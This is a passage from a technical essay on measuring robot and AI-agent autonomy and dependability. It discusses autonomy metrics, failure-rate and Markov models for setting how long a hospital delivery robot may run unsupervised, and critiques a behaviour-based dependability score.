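A later model, the Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential, is meant to avoid some of these problems by predicting a robot's ability to act autonomously before it receives a mission. It keeps autonomy separate from performance, so a robot that works without human help has the same autonomy level whether it succeeds or fails completely at its mission. This is hard to reconcile with Zacharaki and Kostavelis's definition, under which complete failure would be the best evidence that the robot had little autonomy. RoboticLab also describes a third model, Mission Performance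 Potential, which is based on the assumption that performance can drop when autonomy increases.

Antsaklis, an engineer who works on control systems, took a more mathematical approach. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve the goals under those uncertainties by itself. The level of autonomy is

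$$L = M_G \times M_U$$

where $M_G$ measures the goals and $M_U$ the uncertainties. An airport train and a driverless car both carry passengers from one place to another, but the car has to cope with pedestrians, weather and other drivers, so $M_U$ is much larger. For road vehicles, Antsaklis sets $M_G$ at 10 throughout and lets $M_U$ rise from 0.1 for a car with no automation to 10 for one that can drive itself anywhere. Their levels of autonomy are therefore 1 and 100.

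Antsaklis also assumes that the need for outside intervention, $M_I$, is inversely proportional to the uncertainty a system can handle, so that $L = M_G / M_I$. His example is a thermostat that keeps a home comfortable while using little energy. Residents have to change the setting on a simple model when they go out or go to bed. A smart model uses occupancy sensors and needs less attention, so it has more autonomy. If $M_I$ is just the number of adjustments, and residents adjust the simple model fourteen times a week and the smart one twice, the smart one scores seven times as high.

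This comes close to measuring autonomy by time alone, but Antsaklis also counts interventions made when nothing has gone wrong, such as residents turning down the heating before going to bed. An engineer counting failures would leave these out. The formula also fails for a system that never needs intervention, because dividing by zero gives it infinite autonomy however modest its goals.

Reliability can enter Antsaklis's measure in two places. A goal can include a probability, such as a 95 percent chance of keeping a system stable, and the uncertainties can include faults inside the system. Antsaklis also assumes that an autonomous system can repeat its performance over long periods. But his paper gives no general procedure for putting numbers on goals and uncertainties. He chose the values of 10 and 0.1 for cars as calibrations.

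Gyagenda and Roth do give a procedure. They list the capabilities a robot needs for a particular task and operating domain, and set a required accuracy and response time for each. For each capability *i*, $C_{rel,i}$ is the variance that the requirement allows divided by the actual variance, and $C_{res,i}$ is the response time allowed divided by the actual response time. Either score is 0 if the robot misses the requirement. The *level* of autonomy depends on whether the robot meets the requirements everywhere or only in some places. Its *degree* of autonomy shows how far it exceeds them. For *n* capabilities,

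$$\text{DoA}=n^2\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{C_{rel,i}\,C_{res,i}}\right]^{-1}$$

which is *n* times the harmonic mean of the products $C_{rel,i}\,C_{res,i}$. A robot that only just meets every requirement gets a degree of *n*.

They illustrate this with two imaginary vehicles and seven driving capabilities. Vehicle A can control its position along the road to within a metre. That is accurate enough for motorways, where the limit is 1.4 metres, but not for built-up areas, where it is 29 centimetres, so A's level is 2 out of 4. Vehicle B can control its position to within 15 centimetres and meets every requirement in both places, so its level is 4. Yet on motorways A has the higher degree, 27.5 against 23.5. The degree is a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on its smallest terms, and B's control of its sideways speed is only just accurate enough for a motorway. This cancels out much of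 the benefit of its precise positioning.

Gyagenda and Roth use "reliability" to mean a lack of scatter in the robot's errors, rather than the usual sense of working without failure. They assume that the errors average zero. This assumption matters because a robot that always stops half a metre to the left of its dock has very little scatter but can't charge. They also take it as implied that a fully autonomous system is available 100 percent of the time. A van that broke down every afternoon could therefore have an excellent degree of autonomy, even though its owner couldn't leave it alone for a day.

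For AI agents that work in software, the best-known time-based measure is the time horizon of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that an agent completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, so a horizon of 20 hours doesn't mean that the agent can be left alone for 20 hours. It may finish or fail much sooner than a human would. How long it can be left alone depends on how often and how badly it goes wrong. At a 50 percent success rate, it fails half of the tasks at the horizon, and the figure doesn't reflect how much damage those failures do.

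### Does dependability measure autonomy?

A thermostat can switch a boiler on and off for ten years without a repair. It is more dependable than almost any robot, and people forget about it until they want to change the setting. But it decides only whether the room is too cold, so few people would call it highly autonomous.

A robot that maps a collapsed mine may be autonomous but not dependable. Radio doesn't reach it, so it has to choose its own route, judge whether the floor will bear its weight and decide when to turn back. It plans, recognises situations and diagnoses its own problems, as autonomous systems do according to Lussier and colleagues. But it isn't dependable if it gets stuck on one run in three.

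These examples are extreme, but the pattern may be common. The 2015 edition of the European roadmap says that robots with the same technology will inevitably be less dependable in highly variable environments than in structured ones where little moves. It also says that robots can be expected to be more dependable at short, repetitive tasks than at long ones. Jobs that demand a lot of autonomy therefore tend to make robots less dependable. In a ranking of robots across many jobs by how long people can leave them alone, the ones that decide the least might come first.

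The same problem arises when someone modifies a single robot. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot keeps taking wrong turns, so the hospital lays a magnetic strip on the floor for the robot to follow and switches off its route planning. The robot now fails half as often, and the technician can leave it alone for twice as long. If dependability measured autonomy, the hospital would have made the robot more autonomous by removing its ability to plan.

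Zacharaki and Kostavelis could reply that their higher levels are about decisions. A level 4 robot that puts the blood samples before the linen is planning, and one that notices a failing scanner is diagnosing. Antsaklis likewise counts failure detection and reconfiguration among the ways to increase a system's autonomy. This is a good point, since a robot that can try the second lift when the first doesn't come will need help less often. But a better bearing can also make a robot more dependable, so an operator who knows only that a robot ran for a week without help can't tell whether its autonomy or its hardware was responsible.

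How long a robot can be left alone sometimes has little to do with its dependability or autonomy. Zacharaki, Kostavelis and Dokas mention HERALD, a search-and-rescue robot that can fly and also crawl like a snake, but could operate for only 17 minutes with its maximum payload. They take this as proof that such a complex machine struggles to be dependable and therefore autonomous. Rescuers couldn't leave HERALD alone for an hour, but if the battery lasts 17 minutes every time, they can depend on it for a quarter of an hour. A bigger battery would extend that time without helping the robot make decisions.

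Dependability makes more sense as a limit on the autonomy that people should grant. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used reliability this way in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different level, which describes how the work is divided between human and machine. They first choose provisional levels by considering the effects on the human, such as workload, loss of skill and complacency. They then check these levels against further criteria, including the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions going wrong.

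Suppose the hospital's robot can read the label on a medicine drawer and unlock it, but misreads one label in 200. The hospital might let it drive to the ward alone and have a nurse confirm the label before the drawer opens. The robot can still choose a drawer, but the hospital has decided not to let it. If the drawers held only pillowcases, the same error rate would be no reason to involve a nurse. The limit therefore depends on what is at stake as well as on the robot. The 2015 roadmap makes a similar point about decisions in healthcare and space, where mistakes have serious consequences and a robot needs much more confidence in its reading of sensor data. Zacharaki and Kostavelis's journal article refers to the amount of autonomy a system *can* retain, which fits this view better than their plan to quantify autonomy by measuring dependability.

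How long people actually leave a robot alone also depends on things other than the robot. Suppose the hospital abolishes the post of night porter to save money. The robot's unsupervised time goes from a few minutes to eight hours from one night to the next, with no change to its code. Only the hospital's dependence on the robot has increased, or its trust, if trust means accepted dependence, and this trust may be more than the robot deserves. Another hospital may pay somebody to follow an excellent robot around because its insurer requires it. A record of unsupervised hours is evidence about the robot only if somebody also records what went wrong during them.

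The measure is easiest to defend when the task and operating domain are fixed. If two delivery robots do the same errands on the same wards, and the hospital applies the same standard of acceptable failure to both, the one it can leave alone for a week is more independent of people than the one it can leave alone for a night. Fixing the task and domain also removes the need to compare the thermostat with the mine robot. Antsaklis's formula gives the same ranking, because only the need for intervention differs when goals and uncertainties are held constant. Gyagenda and Roth go further and limit autonomous functioning to a specific task and operating domain from the start.

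Fixing the domain also removes an opportunity to cheat. Gyagenda and Roth criticise the disengagement rate, which California devised to compare self-driving cars, because companies can lower it by choosing easy routes, quiet times of day and good weather. They also object that it ignores how complex the surroundings are and how well the car drives. A company could increase its unsupervised time in the same ways, but not if somebody else chooses the routes.

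This defence works if autonomy means independence from humans, but not if it means making decisions. On wards where a magnetic strip is good enough, a cart that follows the strip may still run unattended for longer than a robot that plans its own routes. One could accept this result, since a hospital that only wants its linen delivered doesn't need a robot that makes such decisions. But the stated operating domain would then have to include the strip, the doors that staff prop open and the beds they keep off the line. Otherwise the cart gets credit for work that people did in advance.

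## Calculating a permitted time without supervision

Once a hospital has set its robot's errands and operating domain, it can calculate how many hours the robot may run unsupervised between a technician's visits. To do this, it needs to estimate how often the robot fails and decide how much risk of failure to accept.

### From a failure rate to a number of hours

Suppose the hospital buys a better delivery robot, which works day and night and fails once every 200 working hours on average. Those 200 hours are its mean time to failure (MTTF). The simplest assumption is that the robot's failure rate, λ, never changes. Under that assumption, if the robot is working now, its chance of failing in the next hour is about 1 in 200, however long it has already run.

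To get through a night, the robot has to get through every hour of it, so the chances multiply. It has a 99.5 percent chance of lasting one hour, 99.5 percent of that of lasting two, and so on. Its reliability over t hours is therefore

$$R(t)=e^{-\lambda t}=e^{-t/\mathrm{MTTF}}$$

where e is about 2.718. This is the exponential distribution, the only one with a constant failure rate, as Butler and Johnson (1995) point out in *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, a NASA tutorial. They report that mature electronic devices do fail this way in experiments. If a machine needs all of its parts, and the parts fail independently, their failure rates simply add up. The robot might have a rate of 0.001 per hour for its motors, 0.0005 for its laser scanners, 0.0015 for its battery and charging contacts and 0.002 for its computer, which makes 0.005 in all, or one failure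 in 200 hours.

Now let p be the probability of failure that the hospital will tolerate in one unsupervised stretch. The longest permitted stretch, T, is the one for which R(T) = 1 − p. Solving for T gives

$$T=-\mathrm{MTTF}\times\ln(1-p)$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the hospital tolerates a 5 percent chance of failure, T is 200 × 0.0513, or about 10.3 hours.

The permitted time is far less than the robot's mean time to failure (MTTF) of 200 hours, because the robot has only a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. When the accepted risk of failure, p, is small, the permitted time, T, is close to p times the MTTF, so a hospital that wants a tenth of the risk gets roughly a tenth of the time. At a risk of 1 percent the robot may work alone for two hours, and at 0.1 percent for twelve minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same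 formula to software agents. In this model, the tasks an agent completes 99 percent of the time are about one seventieth as long as those it completes half of the time.

The formula also quantifies euRobotics' requirement that the MTTF be "much greater" than the mission time. The MTTF must be 19.5 times the mission time for a 5 percent risk, and about 100 times for a 1 percent risk.

If the failure rate is constant and a technician finds the robot working after ten hours, it can be left unsupervised for another 10.3 hours at the same risk. The visit limits how long a failed robot can go unnoticed, but doesn't make the robot any less likely to fail.

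### Downtime and harm

Availability, in the long run, is working time divided by working time plus downtime:

$$A=\frac{\mathrm{MTTF}}{\mathrm{MTTF}+D}$$

where D is the average downtime after a failure. With an attendant in the building and a one-hour repair, the robot's availability is 200/201, or 99.5 percent. If a failed robot also waits an average of 12 hours for somebody to find it, availability falls to 200/213, or 93.9 percent. The robot now spends about twelve times as much of its life out of action.

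An average wait of 12 hours is what one would expect if a technician came once a day, because a failure is about equally likely to happen at any time between two visits. For visits T hours apart and repairs that take r hours, D is therefore roughly T/2 + r, and the longest interval that achieves a required availability A is

$$T=2\left[\mathrm{MTTF}\times\frac{1-A}{A}-r\right]$$

If the hospital wants 95 percent, the technician has to visit every 19 hours. The approximation is good as long as T is much shorter than the MTTF. A robot that can raise an alarm doesn't have to wait for the next visit, but somebody has to be ready to answer, which is a form of supervision.

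The calculation so far treats a robot that stops beside the wall the same as one that runs into a patient. Suppose 2 percent of the robot's failures are dangerous. The rate of dangerous failures is then 0.02/200, or 1 in 10,000 hours, and the chance of one in a day's work is about 0.24 percent. If the hospital will accept a 0.2 percent chance of a dangerous failure per unsupervised stretch, the first formula, with 10,000 hours in place of the MTTF, gives a permitted time of 20 hours.

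The hospital now has a limit of 10.3 hours for completing the work, 19 for availability and 20 for safety. It has to respect all three, so the permitted time is the shortest, 10.3 hours.

The safety limit needs more care than the others because, if the failure rate is constant, shortening T doesn't lower the yearly risk. A robot that works without pause for a year at this rate has a 58 percent chance of at least one dangerous failure, whether a technician visits every twenty hours or every five. More frequent visits would prevent harm only if the technician could spot warning signs, such as a worn brake, and in that case the failure rate wouldn't be constant. A hospital should therefore also set a limit on harm per year. If the robot exceeds that limit, changing T won't bring it back within it.

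### Coverage

Some faults need not stop the robot, because it can recover by itself, for example by restarting a frozen scanner. The robot's coverage, c, is the probability that this recovery succeeds. In *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, Bobbio (1990) credits the idea to Bouricius and colleagues at IBM, who used a single number to describe how well a computer could replace a broken module with a spare.

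If the robot handles a share c of the faults that would otherwise have stopped it, only the remaining 1 − c lead to failures, so

$$\mathrm{MTTF}_{\text{effective}}=\frac{\mathrm{MTTF}}{1-c}$$

With 90 percent coverage, the effective MTTF rises from 200 to 2,000 hours, and the time permitted at a 5 percent risk rises from 10.3 to about 103 hours. The robot could work without supervision from Monday morning until Friday afternoon.

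But this is true only if the robot also handles dangerous faults. Restarting a frozen scanner doesn't help with a scanner that reports an empty corridor when a patient is in it. If the robot handles only harmless faults, its dangerous failures are as frequent as before, and safety becomes the tightest limit.

| What the robot handles | Completing the work (5% risk) | Availability (95%) | Safety (0.2% risk) | Permitted time |
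|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 hours | 19 hours | 20 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 90% of faults, none of them dangerous | 103 hours | 209 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 90% of faults, dangerous ones included | 103 hours | 209 hours | 200 hours | 103 hours |

In the middle row, the robot's record looks ten times better, but the hospital can only double the time the robot works unsupervised. The share of failures that are dangerous has also risen from 2 percent to 20 percent.

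A small error in c changes the permitted time a lot, because the time depends on 1 − c. If the true coverage is 85 percent instead of 90, the permitted time falls from 103 hours to 68. Avizienis and colleagues write that coverage has a "drastic influence" on measures of dependability, and Butler and Johnson's calculations support this. They modelled a ten-hour mission run by three computers that vote on every result, each failing once in 10,000 hours. If no single fault could bring the system down, it failed about 3 times in a million missions. If one fault in ten could, it failed about 300 times in a million. To fail less than once in a billion missions, a system of five better computers would have to survive more than 99.9998 percent of faults. Butler and Johnson thought it impractical to measure anything that accurately, and suggested removing single points of failure from the design.

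The formula for effective MTTF also assumes that the robot can go on recovering for ever. That is reasonable for a restart, but not for spare parts. Take a robot with two scanners, both running, that can drive on either. If each fails at rate λ, the first failure comes after 1/(2λ) hours on average. The robot survives it with probability c and then has another 1/λ hours on the remaining scanner. The average time until scanner trouble stops the robot is

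$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}+\frac{c}{\lambda}$$

A robot with one scanner would last 1/λ on average. A second scanner extends that time by only half, even with perfect coverage. If coverage is below 50 percent, the second scanner shortens it, because two scanners fail twice as often as one and the robot would not cope with most of those failures.

A figure like 90 percent can come from injecting faults and counting the recoveries, or from a model of the recovery process. In *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Dugan and Trivedi (1989) modeled permanent, intermittent and transient errors, as well as events that interfere with a recovery. They found that trying to recover from a transient error can make a system less reliable than immediately taking the affected part out of use.

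Suppose the robot's scanner produces an impossible reading. The cause may be transient, such as a burst of electrical noise, or permanent. The robot can switch the scanner off for the rest of the night and use the other one, with, say, a 1 percent chance of failure before morning. Or it can restart the scanner, test it and carry on. If 20 percent of such errors are permanent and the test catches 90 percent of those, then 2 percent of restarts leave the robot driving on false readings, which is worse than the 1 percent risk of switching the scanner off. With these numbers, restarting is the better policy only if the test catches more than about 96 percent of permanent errors. Dugan and Trivedi reached the same general conclusion, that retrying is better only if error detection is nearly perfect.

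Using a single number for coverage also means treating recovery as instantaneous, although a second fault may arrive before the robot has dealt with the first. *Conservativeness of Reliability Estimates Based on Instantaneous Coverage* compared this simplification with models that include the steps of fault handling, and found that it gives a lower bound on reliability, so any error it introduces is on the cautious side.

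### Markov models

A Markov model considers completing the work, downtime and harm together, whereas the separate limits treat them as unrelated. As in WSEIAC's method, the engineer lists the robot's possible states, but then gives each transition between them an hourly rate instead of a probability for the whole mission. The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state.

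Three states are enough for the delivery robot: working (W), safely stopped (S) and harmful failure (H). It moves from W to S at a rate a of 0.0049 per hour and from W to H at a rate b of 0.0001, which add up to the original 0.005. Somebody gets a stopped robot going again at a rate m. Nothing leads out of H, because the hospital would withdraw the robot. If P with a subscript is the probability of being in a state, and a dash marks its rate of change, then

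$$P_W'=-(a+b)P_W+mP_S$$
$$P_S'=aP_W-mP_S$$
$$P_H'=bP_W$$

Each line is the flow into a state minus the flow out of it. The rate m is zero with nobody there and 1 per hour with an attendant who takes an hour on average to restart the robot. A robot that starts in W has the following probabilities after 24 hours.

| State after 24 hours | Nobody there | Attendant restarts it |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 88.7% | 99.3% |
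| Safely stopped | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful failure | 0.23% | 0.24% |

The robot on its own has a reliability of 88.7 percent. Its safety, the probability that it is either working or harmlessly stopped, is 99.8 percent. An attendant who restarts the robot makes it much more likely to be working, but also slightly increases the chance of harm, because a stopped robot can't run into anybody. An attendant who also watched the robot and could hit the emergency stop would lower b. To use the model, the hospital therefore has to decide which kind of supervision it is giving up.

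Modellers can easily add too many states, such as driving slowly on one scanner. Ten parts that can each be working or broken already give 1,024 combinations. Butler and Johnson, who call reliability modelling an art at best, advise using the smallest set of characteristics that describes how the system behaves when faults occur. They regard a model as useless if nobody can measure its rates. Bobbio notes that the equations can also become numerically unstable when some rates are many orders of magnitude larger than others, as when a scanner restarts in seconds but fails once in 2,000 hours.

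When a robot works among people, some of the important states are those of the people around it. Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, used one state machine for the robot's mobile base, another for its sensors and perception, and a third for any humans present. They then solved the combined model with PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such models. This describes harm better than a fixed rate b does, because a robot with a blind scanner hurts somebody only if somebody is in its way.

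### Where a constant failure rate misleads

Motors and bearings wear out, so their failure rate rises with use. New machines often have the opposite problem, with loose connectors and untested code that cause trouble in the first weeks. The usual way to allow for both is the Weibull distribution,

$$R(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls with time if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. The table gives the permitted time at a 5 percent risk for three robots that all have an MTTF of 200 hours.

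| Failure pattern | k | Permitted time when new | Permitted time after 200 hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early faults | 0.6 | 56 minutes | 13.6 hours |
| Constant rate | 1 | 10.3 hours | 10.3 hours |
| Mostly wear | 2 | 51 hours | 6.4 hours |

Somebody who knew only the MTTF would leave all three robots unsupervised for 10.3 hours. That is about eleven times too long for the first robot when it is new, and too long for the last one once it has some wear. A hospital can run in a new robot under supervision and replace parts before they wear out, so that it works unsupervised only in the middle of its life, when its failure rate is closest to constant.

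A fleet's failure rate can also fall without any robot becoming more reliable. If half the robots fail every 50 hours on average and the other half every 350, the fleet's failure rate drops over time because the less reliable robots fail first and are no longer counted. The permitted time is 2.6 hours for a less reliable robot and 18 hours for a more reliable one, so any average of the two would be too long for the former and too short for the latter.

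The same question has come up for software agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found values of k around 0.6. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that such curves can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant rate, can produce the same curve. Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. In four experiments on two language models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. A robot's owner makes a similar assumption when using hundreds of one-hour trials to justify leaving it unsupervised for an eight-hour night, during which the battery runs down and small position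 errors build up.

Ord also warns that estimates for very high reliability are uncertain. Two curves that fitted the agents' results about equally well differed by a factor of 20 in the task length they predicted for 99 percent success. Most data come from the middle of the curve, but a hospital that tolerates only a 1 percent failure rate needs an estimate from its far end.

Surroundings also change the failure rate. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, a report from Carnegie Mellon University, extends mean time to failure to account for operating conditions. One way to calculate with changing conditions is to add up the failure rate over the hours until it reaches a limit set by the tolerated risk. For a 5 percent risk, the limit is 0.0513. If the delivery robot fails once in 400 hours in empty corridors at night, the eight hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. add 0.02. If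 the corridors are busy from then on and it fails once in 50 hours, it reaches the limit about an hour and a half later, shortly after 7.30 a.m. If the same robot were sent out at the start of a busy afternoon, it would have to be back under supervision in just over two and a half hours. Butler and Johnson do something similar for Markov models, solving one phase of a mission and starting the next from the resulting probabilities.

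Software faults fit the formula worst. The older delivery robot, whose wheel count rolls over after 25 kilometres, cannot fail from this fault before then and will almost certainly have the wrong position afterwards. An average over many nights describes neither situation. Restarting a robot may not help. If its software can't cope with a mirrored lift door, it will fail at that door again ten minutes later, so its failures come in runs rather than at random. Operators can still count failures per hour if the robot meets awkward situations in a steady mixture, but the count stops being valid when the hospital installs more mirrors. In 2004, Avizienis and colleagues listed safety with respect to accidental development faults among the things that people considered infeasible to evaluate, or for which an evaluation gave no meaningful result, because the probability theory for it was missing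 or not widely accepted.

A time that is acceptable for one robot may not be acceptable for a fleet. If each of twenty robots has a 5 percent chance of failing in 10.3 hours, the chance that all of them are still working at the end is only 36 percent if they fail independently. Often, though, failures share a cause. If a hospital keeps two of these robots so that one can take over from the other, independent failures would stop both in the same period 0.25 percent of the time. If one failure in ten has a cause that stops both, such as a bad software update or a wireless outage, that rises to about 0.7 percent. *Stochastic analysis of a maintainable robot‐safety system with common‐cause failures* (Dhillon and Li, 2004) includes such shared causes in a Markov analysis of one robot with several redundant safety units. In a fleet, shared causes also make the estimate of downtime unreliable, because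 a technician who can repair one robot in an hour may arrive to find twenty waiting.

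## Scoring dependability from a robot's behaviour during a mission

Models based on failure rates sort a robot's condition into a few states, such as working and stopped. A hospital delivery robot can be undependable while still in the "working" state, for instance by driving too close to the beds or reaching every ward ten minutes late. Beginning with *Behavior based definition of dependability for autonomous mobile systems* (2007), Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin tried to calculate dependability from a robot's behaviour during a mission.

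Rüdiger and colleagues complain that the classical definitions of dependability give no repeatable way to compute it and ignore the system's dynamics, meaning how its condition changes from moment to moment. They give the example of a light bulb, which usually fails when it is switched on and seldom while it is burning steadily. They go too far in arguing that purely probabilistic models can't reflect this, since Hosford already allowed for separate failure rates while a system warms up. Their better argument is that a system with no chance of a fault may still not do what its users expect, because the model doesn't describe what they expect.

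### The mission as a trajectory

They describe a system from the outside, using a framework by the control theorist Jan Willems. In this framework, a system consists of a span of time, a space of observable values, and a set of trajectories, each of which gives a value for every moment. For the delivery robot, the values could be positions on the hospital's floor plan, and the set would contain every drive that its motors and the walls allow. The mission is one trajectory from this set, so it fixes where the robot should be at each moment of the night. The robot is dependable over a period if it can accomplish the mission, at least to some degree, throughout that period.

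The attributes of dependability can then be defined using sets. A robot is available at an instant if its state is inside the set of admissible behaviour, and reliable over an interval if its state stays there. It is safe if its state stays inside a larger set that surrounds the first, beyond which the consequences are catastrophic. A robot that strays into an empty side corridor may leave the first set but not the second. A robot is maintainable if it can return to the first set within a certain time, by itself or with human help. Help counts much as it does in the IEC's definition, so a porter who pushes the robot back on course improves its maintainability.

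In *Behavior Based Description of Dependability* (2007), Rüdiger and colleagues cut the list to safety, availability and maintainability. They put safety first and held that a robot must never violate its safety requirements, even if that stops it from doing its job. They dropped confidentiality as unimportant for mobile robots, treated integrity as part of safety and called reliability redundant once availability requirements are set. Dropping reliability, which they restored in their 2008 chapter, was probably a mistake, because a robot that often freezes for a few seconds can have good availability and still never finish a twenty-minute errand without a failure.

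### From deviation to a score

The chapter requires a score without units that lies between 0 and 1 and falls strictly over time. In *Behavior Based Estimation of Dependability for Autonomous Mobile Systems Using Particle Filter* (2008), Rüdiger and colleagues give it as

$$D=1-\frac{1}{t_m}\int_0^{t_m}\varepsilon^2(t)\,dt$$

where $t_m$ is the length of the mission and $\varepsilon^2$ is the robot's deviation at each moment. In other words, the score is one minus the average deviation. If only the robot's position counts, the deviation is

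$$\varepsilon_m^2(t)=1-e^{-\left(\frac{w(t)-w_m(t)}{w_{dev}}\right)^2}$$

where $w$ is the actual position, $w_m$ the position that the mission prescribes and $w_{dev}$ a distance that sets how strictly to judge an error. If $w_{dev}$ is one metre, a robot 10 centimetres off course has a deviation of 0.01, one 83 centimetres off has 0.5, and one two metres off has 0.98. Beyond that the deviation hardly changes, so a robot in the wrong building scores about the same as one on the wrong side of a wide corridor.

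The chapter adds more terms, each also between 0 and 1. The safety term compares the robot's distance from the edge of the safe area with what that distance would be if the robot were following its mission exactly. The timing term compares the actual time with the time when the mission should have brought the robot to its present position. This suits the chapter's example, a heart-lung machine, but the delivery robot returns to the pharmacy six times a night and stands on its dock for an hour, so its position doesn't determine a time. The reliability term is the probability that the robot fails during the mission, and the availability term is the probability that it is out of order at a given moment. Both come from failure-rate models.

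Two robots that drive identically can score differently because their forecast failure rates differ. A breakdown can also count twice, first in the forecast and then as a deviation when the robot stops moving.

### Simulated trains and a particle filter

Rüdiger and colleagues tested the score on a simulated train that has to reach a series of stopping points in 2,400 time units. A reference model of the train generates the desired trajectory, and a second model represents the real train. In one run, they added a constant error to the second train's measured position, as a faulty starting position or slipping wheels might. In another, they added random noise. In a second example, they also scored the train's speed, which they multiplied by a constant to imitate a wrong parameter, and then added a speed range that the train must not leave. They plotted the scores but didn't compare them with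 any other measure, such as passengers' opinions or how often the train missed its stop.

An operator would like to know the score before the mission ends, so Rüdiger and colleagues split the integral into a past part and a predicted future part. For the prediction, they use a particle filter, a program that keeps many guesses of the robot's position and heading. At each step, it moves every guess according to a model of the robot's motion plus some random noise. It then compares the guesses with the latest sensor readings, copies those that fit well and discards those that fit badly. To predict future steps, it moves the guesses forward without new readings.

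They tested this on a simulated robot with two driven wheels and a castor, adding noise to simulate worn sensors and motors. Over about 45 seconds the score fell from 1 to roughly 0.93, and it fell faster in turns, where the robot couldn't follow its path exactly. The score predicted four steps ahead stayed close to the measured one. In a second simulation, from *Behavior Based Dependability Estimation* (2008), the robot had to follow a hallway without hitting the walls, and the filter predicted only one step ahead.

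Both forecasts are far too short for a hospital that wants to leave a robot alone for eight hours. They also depend on an accurate estimate of the robot's position. The filter's observation model uses only wheel readings, and according to the chapter, wear reduces a wheel's radius and makes positions calculated from wheel turns inaccurate. If the wheels have lost 1 percent of their radius, a robot that calculates it has driven 50 metres has actually driven 49.5, yet the score it computes stays near 1. A simulation provides the true position for comparison, but a hospital would need another sensor or a person watching to detect the error.

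### Does the score fall over time?

Rüdiger and colleagues want the score to fall throughout a mission, because trouble becomes more likely the longer a system runs. With the formula above, the score can never rise, since deviations only add up, but it stays level whenever the robot is exactly on course. A robot that never deviates keeps a score of 1 for the whole mission. The reliability term would make the score fall even then, as long as the robot has some chance of failing.

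Another version in the same papers divides the past deviation by the time elapsed, which makes it a running average. A robot that spends its first minute completely off course and then drives perfectly scores 0.9 after ten minutes and 0.99 after a hundred. *Behavior Based Dependability Estimation* also has a version that adds the average past deviation to the average predicted deviation and subtracts the sum from 1. A robot with a constant deviation of 0.1 would score 0.8 during the mission but 0.9 at the end.

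A score that can't rise isn't obviously better for someone deciding whether to go home. It is lower for a robot that went astray at 10 p.m. and has driven well since than for one that has just begun to drift towards the stairs. The predicted part of the score matters more for this decision, but it also relies most on the model.

### A collision that costs one hundredth

Suppose two delivery robots each have a mission of 100 minutes. The first spends ten minutes at a deviation of 0.5, driving on the wrong side of an empty corridor, and otherwise doesn't deviate. It loses 10 × 0.5 / 100 and scores 0.95. The second leaves its route completely for one minute, a deviation of 1, and knocks down a patient before returning. It loses 1/100 and scores 0.99.

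If the second robot had stopped beside the patient and waited for help, it would have fallen behind its mission for the rest of the night. With a collision halfway through, it would have scored about 0.5. The formula therefore gives a robot a higher score for driving on after hitting somebody than for stopping. *Behavior Based Dependability Estimation* explicitly allows a system to leave the safe area, return and become fully operable again.

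The safety term ought to help, but the version in that paper can't be right as printed. It is

$$d_S=1-e^{\left(\frac{\min|S-w_m|}{\min|S-w|}\right)^2}$$

where the numerator is the mission's distance from the edge of the safe area and the denominator is the robot's. When the robot is exactly on its mission, the fraction is 1 and the term is about −1.7, which *raises* the score. As the robot approaches the edge, the term goes to minus infinity. A missing minus sign in the exponent would explain the second problem but not the first, because a robot exactly on its mission would then have a safety deviation of 0.63. Something simpler, such as one minus the ratio of the robot's distance to the mission's (and zero if the robot is further from danger than planned), would do what the chapter describes.

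Even a corrected term wouldn't be enough, because it too is averaged over the mission. If the terms are rescaled to keep the score between 0 and 1, one minute out of 100 can lower it by at most 0.01, whatever happens in that minute. If they are simply added, a minute with both position and safety at their worst lowers the score by 0.02, and the robot that hit the patient still scores higher, at 0.98.

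The group later let designers weight the terms. Wagner, Atkinson and Badreddin (2009), in *Towards a Practical, Unified Dependability Measure for Dynamic Systems*, concluded that there is no generic way of combining the attributes, because the right combination depends on the application. They said designers should instead write "acceptability functions", which rate how acceptable a given behaviour is. In their example, a simulated heating controller, safety has a weight of 0.4, and performance and reliability have 0.3 each. If position and safety were the only terms, the hospital could rank the robot that hit the patient below the first robot by giving safety more than 80 percent of the weight, provided the first robot was never near anybody. The robot that hit the patient would still score 0.99, and the first only slightly more. If the collision lasted one second, safety would need more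 than 99.6 percent of the weight.

Wagner (2015) presented the integrated measure as a main contribution of *Modeling, Analysis, and Design of Dependable Systems with Application to Robotics*. The version in Wagner's (2022) talk *Intelligent Dependable Autonomous Systems* still adds up weighted performance and safety over time.

Benchmarks for self-driving cars avoid part of this problem by multiplying. In NAVSIM, which scores short driving plans, the formula as *PlanWAM* (2026) gives it is

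$$\mathrm{PDMS}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,TTC+5\,EP+2\,C}{12}$$

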